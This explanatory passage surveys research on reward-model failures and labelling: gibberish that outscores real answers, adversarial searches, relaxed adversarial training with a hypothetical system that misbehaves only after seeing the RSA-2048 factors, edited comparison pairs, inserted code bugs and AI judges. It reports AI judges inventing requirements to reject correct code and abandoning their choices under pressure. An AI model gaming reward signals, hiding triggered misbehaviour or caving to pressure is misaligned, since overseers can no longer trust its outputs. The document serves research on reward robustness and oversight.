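One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response consisted of repeated programming terms mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages. It scored 43.8, while GPT-5's story scored 30.6.

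The first kind of gibberish scored an average of 16 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a rater should choose GPT-5's answer about once in ten million comparisons. Zhang and colleagues judged the text to be gibberish themselves and report no study with raters. The lack of such a study would seriously weaken a claim about tone or helpfulness, but it hardly matters here because the response contains no sentences.

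The reward model gave random text low scores, so it does not simply reward anything unfamiliar. Testing it on random nonsense would not have revealed the problem, because only a search guided by its scores found the patterns that it wrongly scored highly. These patterns can also be fragile. When the researchers cut the first kind of gibberish to seven-eighths of its length, its average score fell from over 30 to about 7, well below GPT-5's.

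A second reward model, built on a different language model, had the same weakness. Gibberish beat GPT-5's answers 98% of the time when found by one search and 93% when found by the other, compared with 1% for random text.

An ordinary chatbot in training might never write such text. It starts out producing readable language, and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages it from stopping. Zhang and colleagues deliberately removed both restrictions. Their results show that the reward model is badly wrong about some text, but they don't show how likely ordinary training is to produce that text.

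This gibberish is far from the reward model's training data and people can easily judge it, so it is the kind of failure human labels are best at fixing. It is also reasonable to label it as worse without asking anyone, because a good answer, even an unusual one, is very unlikely to look like this. Zhang and colleagues propose training on such examples, though they did not test whether this would stop a new search from finding different gibberish.

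### What a clean result can hide

An adversarial test counts a response as a reward model failure only if human raters reject it. If a wrong answer persuades the raters to approve it, they agree with the reward model, and the attack appears to have failed.

Suppose a search finds 1,000 bad responses that the reward model scores highly. Half are nonsense and half are persuasive errors. Raters reject 98% of the nonsense but only 30% of the persuasive errors, roughly the rate in Wen and colleagues' reading task after training with a general reward model. They report 490 cases of nonsense and 150 persuasive errors. If retraining fixes everything they reported, 350 of the 360 remaining bad responses are persuasive errors. If the same raters check those 360 responses again and reach the same verdicts, they will report no failures.

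If raters find nothing wrong with the adversarial responses, that is good evidence that the search can no longer find nonsense that the reward model scores highly, but weak evidence that it can't find errors persuasive enough to fool the raters. Such errors may now make up nearly all the remaining failures. They may do further harm if developers add the raters' verdicts to the training data as correct labels.

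Adv-RM searches for responses on which reward models disagree, so it can miss a bad response if all the models score it highly, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Reward models trained on the same labels are likely to share any mistake that the raters made consistently, such as preferring confident legal advice whether or not it is correct. The search would then find no disagreement, and people checking the responses would miss the same errors.

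Most of the failures Adv-RM found seem to have been specific to individual reward models. Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak. A search for disagreement between models should produce this pattern, because it misses the faults they share.

The attacks that people rejected least often are also hard to interpret. In the human check, about a fifth of the responses that Adv-RM found for Nemotron 340B were not judged worse than the ordinary response. Some may have been good answers, others about equal in quality, and a few worse in ways the judges missed, but the verdicts don't show which are which.

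Ziegler and colleagues state this dependence in their problem definition, which assumes that someone can reliably recognise a catastrophic output in any new example during training, even if checking every output after release would cost too much. This assumption was reasonable for injuries in short stories, although less so in borderline cases. It would not be reasonable for long proofs or for the logs of an agent that can hide its errors.

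Tests for persuasive errors need a source of correct answers other than human raters. Developers could take questions with known answers and search for wrong answers that the reward model scores highly. Each one they found would count as a failure, whether or not a rater would have noticed the error. Bukharin and colleagues cite earlier work that trained a checking model adversarially on school mathematics, where a simple rule can verify the answer. They point out that this doesn't extend to reward modelling in general, because most prompts have no such rule. But tests on questions with known answers would at least show whether a reward model that has passed a human-checked test still rewards errors that people tend to miss.

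### Judging a description instead of an example

All these tests need a concrete response for someone to judge. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed dropping that requirement, and Evan Hubinger develops the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). They worry about an AI system that behaves well throughout testing but very badly in some situation testers cannot create, such as a future event nobody can describe in full detail. Under the proposal, the adversary only has to describe a class of situations, and an overseer judges how the system would behave in them.

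Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published the primes, but anyone who had them could check them by multiplying. Suppose a system behaves well until it reads the two primes. Testers can't write an input that triggers the bad behaviour without factoring the number, but they can easily describe one as "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Such a text might well appear once the system is in use.

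Christiano set two conditions for the descriptions. A system must be able to avoid behaving unacceptably under any permitted description without much difficulty, and the adversary must be able to easily find any description under which it does behave unacceptably. The first condition excludes descriptions such as "inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone", which no system could pass because they assume the bad behaviour. Hubinger prefers to allow any description and weight it by how likely it is to come up. For example, if there is a 1% chance that a text that fits a description appears, and a 50% chance that the system would then behave unacceptably, the description contributes a risk of 0.5%.

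"Unacceptable" here means serious misconduct. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. Recognising serious misconduct should be easier for the overseer than deciding which of two good answers is better.

The same idea could apply to reward models. A rater who can't follow a proof can still say that a proof with a false step should score lower than a correct proof of the same theorem. That judgment applies to every such pair, so the rater doesn't have to read any of them. Other descriptions would be harder to judge because the answers they cover differ too much. "Answers that flatter the user" would include a kind word to a nervous beginner and false praise for a dangerous plan, so people might reject the description but approve of many of those answers.

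Even when people know what should happen, they still need to find out what the model would do. A developer who has a concrete response can run the reward model on it and read the score, but a description may not give them anything to run. The overseer in the RSA-2048 example can't produce a single text that fits the description, let alone a representative sample, so they can only predict the system's behaviour by understanding how it works internally.

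Hubinger therefore considers transparency the core problem. The overseer needs to know what information affects the system's decisions and how the system would act on inputs nobody can supply. Hubinger's overseer is an enhanced version of the system, perhaps a person who can consult it, and must know more about the system than the system does.

An overseer who doesn't know whether a system is safe can treat it as risky until there is good evidence that it is safe. This reduces the chance of approving a bad system, but it requires at least one system to be safe, competitive with other systems, and transparent enough for the overseer to confirm its safety. Hubinger considers this condition the most critical. If no such system exists, a careful overseer will reject every candidate, including any safe ones.

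## Training on edited or model-written comparison pairs

Developers can correctly label a pair of proofs even when no rater can follow them. They take a valid proof, break one step in a copy and record the intact version as better. Nobody has to find the mistake, because whoever introduced it knows where it is. Adv-RM similarly labels responses by their source, recording its attacker's responses as worse than ordinary ones.

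Such labels are easy to produce in very large numbers, but they are right only if the edit made the intended change. Developers who don't trust the edit can have an AI judge label the pairs instead, or have people check a sample.

### Pairs made better or worse on purpose

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that makes comparison pairs by editing answers. It starts from about 60,000 pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset. Crome uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to list five qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as accuracy and relevance. The same model then rewrites rejected answers to improve one quality and preferred answers to worsen one. Crome labels each improved version as better than its original, and each original as better than its degraded version.

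For example, Gemini could make the advice about dense bread less accurate by reversing the finger test. It might also make unintended changes, such as shortening the answer, and the reward model could then learn to reward length instead of accuracy.

To prevent this, Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If the user asked how to renew a passport, both bread answers would be useless, so the longer one shouldn't win. If P is the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first answer, the penalty for a tie is

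−½ [log P + log(1 − P)]

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training moves the scores closer together.

People would probably confirm most of these ties, except where one of the useless answers is also offensive or dangerous. But the ties don't directly train the reward model to ignore length or formatting in relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the ties train it to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. A reward model that did this would score the answers in every tied pair equally, but could still overvalue bullet points in every relevant answer.

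Tests on other data suggest that the method does more than that. RewardBench is the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and reWordBench repeats RewardBench's questions with mostly harmless changes, such as paraphrases or extra spaces. The table gives accuracy for a version of the reward model that reads both responses together. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other questions.

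| Training data | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

The constructed pairs did not help the reward model predict UltraFeedback's own labels, but they helped a lot on the other tests, especially when the wording changed. The RewardBench result alone would be weak evidence, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve results on newer tests. The gain on reWordBench is more convincing because it is larger and the test directly targets superficial cues.

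### What Crome takes for granted

Before training, Crome drops the constructed pairs that the reward model would learn little from. A baseline reward model, trained only on the original pairs, predicts the probability that the recorded winner is better, and Crome keeps a pair only if that probability is off by more than 0.2. For example, it drops a pair if the baseline gives the recorded winner a probability of 85%. The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original one.

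The filter can also raise the proportion of wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 constructed labels are wrong because the edit failed, and the baseline strongly agrees with 70% of the correct labels but only 20% of the wrong ones. Removing the labels the baseline strongly agrees with would leave 285 correct labels and 40 wrong ones, raising the error rate from 5% to about 12%. Checking a random sample before filtering would therefore underestimate the error rate in the training data.

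Crome also relies on a language model's ability to name the qualities that matter. Srivastava and colleagues treat everything else about an answer, including its length and format, as irrelevant to its quality. But raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the more structured of two edited responses about as often as reward models did. Numbered steps may make an answer better for a reader following a recipe.

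Crome's results depend partly on which language model names the qualities and makes the edits. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with a weaker model, Gemma 3, Crome's improvement over the original data fell from 6.6 to 4.5 points on RewardBench and from 12.7 to 7.9 on reWordBench. They conclude that the method contributes more than the language model's knowledge. That is fair, since most of the gain remained, but the switch removed over a third of the improvement on reWordBench.

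The starting labels may not be human either. Srivastava and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as human preference data, but Liu and colleagues list it among datasets with automatic labels. If Liu and colleagues are right, Crome's training pairs contained no direct human judgments.

### Bugs that people inserted

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI created items with known answers for CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and explained each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work. They also ran an AI critic three times on the edited code, and were supposed to keep a bug only if the critic missed it at least once.

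Contractors then compared several critiques of the same code. Knowing about one real bug made this easier, because they could look for a critique that mentioned it. They agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that this was because the human comparisons were less consistent.

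CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than contractors reviewing code without help, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors also preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on code with natural errors. Judging a critic only on inserted bugs is therefore risky, especially if it trained mostly on them.

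McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

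The two percentages are not directly comparable. CriticGPT selected the answers behind the 24%, so they probably contained more faults. Some reviewers may also have believed wrong critiques, since CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs. Even so, the result suggests that the original labels missed many faults that people could recognise once CriticGPT pointed them out.

CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's later code reviewer, which can search a whole project and run its code. They write that CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use.

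### Whether inserted faults resemble natural ones

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs were quite different from the errors language models make naturally. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find, partly because the test included only natural errors that a rater had already caught.

In later studies, people have struggled to tell inserted bugs from natural ones. *SWE-Synth* (2025) asked 11 programmers to label bugs as real or synthetic, and they were right 55% of the time across 377 answers, barely better than guessing. *WitnessGym* (2026) and *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) report the same difficulty. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* also tested three AI models on natural bugs and found the same behaviour as on inserted ones. The model that fixed the most bugs also made the most unnecessary changes.

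Inserted bugs can be easier to catch than real ones, even when they look natural. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on 42 hardware designs. Each design had a correct version, a version with a real mistake made by a code-writing model, and a version in which a program had altered a single operation. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 inserted ones, so using the inserted bugs to estimate how often these reviewers miss real ones would give about a third of the true rate.

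How a fault is created seems to matter a great deal. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told an AI agent either to break a program or to add a feature, which sometimes broke the program by accident. The deliberate bugs were less varied. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 55% of them and 41% of the accidental ones. GPT-5 showed a similar gap, but the weaker GPT-4o did slightly better on the accidental bugs.

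Sonwane and colleagues consider the accidental bugs more realistic. The mix of bug types supports this, but the size of the bugs does not, since the accidental ones involved changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 in a standard collection of real bugs. Claude also fixed 71% of those real bugs, so on this measure even the deliberate bugs were harder than real ones. Training on the accidental bugs produced a slightly better bug-fixing model from about half as many examples.

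Collecting natural errors would avoid the problem, but *Tricky²* (2026) calls this infeasible at scale for code written by AI, because researchers often can't find out who or what wrote a program. Natural errors also have to be found before anyone can use them. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, and they point out that such a test can't show whether new problems the reviewer reports are real.

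None of these studies compared how often human raters catch inserted faults with how often they catch natural faults of the same kind. That is the important comparison for reward learning, because developers use inserted faults to estimate how often raters are wrong. Developers could make it by giving raters both versions of Mahmud's designs, or doing the same with proofs or legal advice.

### AI judges that know the answer

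When nobody can know in advance which response is better, developers often ask a language model to judge. This is easiest to justify when the question has a correct answer that the model can work out. In Mahmud's full test of 114 designs, the best three reviewers classified about 97% of the modules correctly without running them, a task few crowd workers could do at all.

Weaker reviewers erred mostly by rejecting correct code. Together, the 12 models rejected correct code 325 times and missed bugs 59 times, and one model rejected 59% of the correct modules. Some rejections were based on requirements the reviewers had invented, for example about coding style. If such a reviewer supplied the labels for a reward model, the policy would learn to meet those invented requirements.

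Trębacz and colleagues accept false alarms in training, where they want to catch as many errors as possible. They don't consider them acceptable in a tool for programmers, who would stop reading its comments. They also warn that a policy trained too hard against its checker may become overly cautious. Comparing two versions side by side can reduce false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct module in 98% of Mahmud's pairs, whichever came first. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer in 20 of 114 pairs when the order was swapped.

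Asking the same judge repeatedly does little good. Mahmud sampled five verdicts per module from each of three models, and each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of modules. Taking the majority did not improve accuracy, so these judges' errors are mostly systematic errors that more labels cannot remove.

Having the judge models give their reason before their verdict helped more, raising the accuracy of three weaker models by about 8 points on average. By default, the models gave the verdict first, and a few reversed it while explaining. Telling the weaker models to check the code step by step, but still to give the verdict first, made their answers three times as long and no more accurate.

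AI judges can also miss faults that any reader would see. In Bukharin and colleagues' test, Llama 405B confirmed far fewer of the attacks on one reward model than people did. A judge that is good at checking hardware may therefore still miss gibberish in the middle of a long answer.

### AI judges of taste

On open-ended questions, an AI judge can at best predict what people would choose. Casu and colleagues compared six AI judges with the five people whose disagreements were mostly about ties. Agreement among the people ranged from 0.30 to 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best AI judge's agreement with the people was 0.32, so it could stand in for one of them about as well as another person could.

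The other judges scored between 0.21 and 0.30. When a judge and a person both picked a winner, they agreed 69–75% of the time. Most of the judges were fairly consistent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict in 116 of 438 cases when given exactly the same question again.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to predict what share of people would prefer each response. The judge states a probability p that a rater will prefer response B, then sees one label y, which is 1 for B and 0 for A, and receives a reward of

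1 − (p − y)²

If 70% of raters prefer B, a judge that predicts 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while one that predicts 1 scores 0.70. The judge therefore scores highest by predicting the real split, even though each pair has only one label. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on 50,000 pairs with one label each produced a better judge than training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each.

The trained judge, a small 9-billion-parameter model, agreed with human annotators on 73% of pairs from a separate dataset, more than GPT-4 did. But its training labels came from Gemini, which Li and colleagues prompted to answer as various made-up people. In their main test, the judge was therefore learning to predict disagreement as Gemini simulated it. The separate dataset is better evidence about people, but it measures agreement with a recorded choice and doesn't show whether the predicted splits in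 opinion match real ones.

### Judges that change their minds

Wu also tested fifteen AI judges for choice blindness. Each judge chose between two responses and explained why. Wu then told the judge it had chosen the other response and asked what made that one better.

Nine of the fifteen models almost always objected, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. But the models could still see their original explanations, so they could catch the error by rereading them.

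Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had given a choice without an explanation. Four models now accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still noticed the false statement nearly every time. They could have worked out their choice again from the two responses, which remained visible.

Pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly stated which response the model had chosen but pushed it to change its choice. Across the thirteen models with valid results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Models that reliably corrected a false statement about their choice still abandoned that choice under pressure.

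As with people, these rates are not error rates for ordinary labels. They matter more when a judge discusses its verdict with another model or when the prompt hints at the answer the developer expects. None of the fifteen models is among the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may resist pressure better. Wu also found that models accepted false statements more readily when their original preference was weak. Labels on close pairs are therefore the easiest to influence, and reversals on those pairs harmed Wu's reward models the most.

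### Asking people to check a model's work

People can check model-written items much faster than they can write their own. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) helped establish the practice of having models write items and people check them. Language models wrote the paper's test questions, and crowd workers checked a sample.

A single agreement figure can hide a lot, as *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) shows. The paper tests whether chatbots apply stored information about a user only when it is appropriate. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of situations in which the same stored preference should guide the answer in one but not in the other. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. They can afford anything in the first situation, but in the second they have only enough credit for the self-service urn.

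Two people independently checked 200 of these pairs, judging in each of the 400 situations whether the preference should apply. They agreed with each other 99.25% of the time. But both confirmed the original labels for only 180 pairs, and for 16 pairs both said the labels were reversed.

The wrong labels were all on pairs that the researchers had edited. Before the check, they had revised the situations in 107 pairs and kept the old labels. Both people confirmed the labels on all 93 unrevised pairs, but on only 87 of the 107 revised ones. The researchers may have revised the most difficult pairs, so editing might not be the only cause. Even so, a label that was right for the original text needs to be checked again after the text is edited.

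Judging the replies was harder. GPT-5.5 had written four replies for each pair of situations. The two people agreed 87.7% of the time on whether a given reply was acceptable, but they chose the same set of acceptable replies in only 62% of situations. The reply that followed the user's preference was supposed to be acceptable wherever the preference applied, but both people accepted it in only 157 of 200 cases.

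### Why high agreement can miss the exceptions

Lu and colleagues also asked whether each request was natural and answerable. The two people agreed in 97.75% of the 400 situations. One flagged three situations and the other flagged six, with none in common. Two people flagging situations at random, at the same rates, would be expected to agree in 97.77% of them. Agreement was high because almost every request looked fine to both people, and it gives no evidence that either could identify the bad ones.

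When nearly all items are easy, people can agree on nearly all of them without being able to judge the rest. The few exceptions can still determine what a test measures. In Mahmud's original set of 120 pairs, every version labeled buggy had failed an automated test, but six of them worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. AI reviewers had judged these six correctly, yet the six pairs, 5% of the set, accounted for half of the bugs the reviewers had apparently missed.

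A random check of 100 of the 120 pairs would include, on average, about five of these six. It would show that roughly 95% of the labels were correct, but not how much the other 5% mattered. Developers can find exceptions more efficiently by looking where other evidence contradicts the label, as Mahmud did by inspecting versions that had only just failed. For constructed pairs, they could check those where a reward model or an AI judge strongly favours the recorded loser. They would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, because a search for contradictions misses mistakes that the labels and the other evidence share.

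### Combining human and AI labels

Liu and colleagues built Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight reward models, by combining a small amount of careful human work with AI labels for millions of pairs. They started with 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and trained on 26 million of them.

In the first stage, the people labelling pairs had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They could consult language models but not simply copy their answers. This assisted rating let them answer many more questions than they could have by reading alone.

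A reward model then predicted the human labels. The procedure looked for up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for each label the model got wrong, fewer for each one it got right, and only one if it was right with 90% confidence. Several language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. Liu and colleagues repeated this eight times and collected about a million pairs.

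The second stage involved no people. If the reward model from the first stage assigned high confidence to a pair's existing label, the pair stayed in the data unchanged. Another reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, helped select from the remaining pairs.

This is almost the reverse of Crome's filter, which keeps pairs that a reward model gets wrong. Crome treats its constructed labels as more reliable than the reward model, so it uses disagreements to correct the model. Liu and colleagues work with internet labels of mixed quality and trust their reward model more, so they take disagreement as a sign that the label may be wrong. If the people in the first stage consistently made a mistake, the second stage would tend to keep pairs that repeated it and treat pairs that contradicted it as suspect.

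The new models performed strongly for their size. The table shows one of them alongside the best earlier open model in Liu and colleagues' comparison, a model almost nine times as large.

| Test | Earlier model (70 billion parameters) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Real human preferences | 64.2% | 70.6% |
| Answers with verifiable correctness | 64.4% | 75.1% |
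| Average of seven tests | 73.8% | 79.3% |

The gain was larger on correctness than on human preferences, perhaps because people's preferences conflict, so no reward model can match them all. Liu and colleagues report that the human labels, the AI labels guided by them, and the strict rules all contributed to the results.

The comparison doesn't show whether human, AI or mixed labels are best in general, because the two models started from different language models and were trained on different data. The same is true of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million pairs, and Crome, which was trained on roughly 200,000. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same pairs several times, changing only who labelled them.

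### Going beyond what raters can judge

Constructed comparison pairs can teach a reward model about faults that no rater would find. If an expert or a program has verified a proof, then pairing it with a copy that has one broken step gives a correctly labeled example, even if no reader can find the error. But someone has to supply the verified original and a way to break it, so the reward model learns only about the kinds of faults that people or language models can already make.

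Constructed labels also don't show how much a fault matters. Bradley–Terry sets the gap between two scores by how often each response wins. The intact proof wins every comparison by design, so no finite gap is large enough, and the gap grows until training ends. Suppose one answer about bread is accurate but rude, and another is friendly but contains a small mistake. Pairs that vary only accuracy or only friendliness don't determine which answer is better, so someone has to compare the two directly.

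An AI judge can make that comparison, and may know more about bread than the rater does. Developers can test the judge's knowledge with questions whose answers are known, but they can test its taste only by checking how well it predicts choices people already make. On some questions, such as whether copies of a mind should each have a vote, people have no settled view yet for the judge to predict. The judge will still answer, and training will treat its answer like any other label.

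Human checkers are limited by what they can see, but the maker of a pair can tell them where to look, so that the label rests on a question they can answer. A contractor who missed a bug in 50 minutes of reading may need only a few minutes to decide whether a marked line is wrong. Similarly, a mathematician could confirm that the altered step in the proof is false without reading the other thirty-nine.
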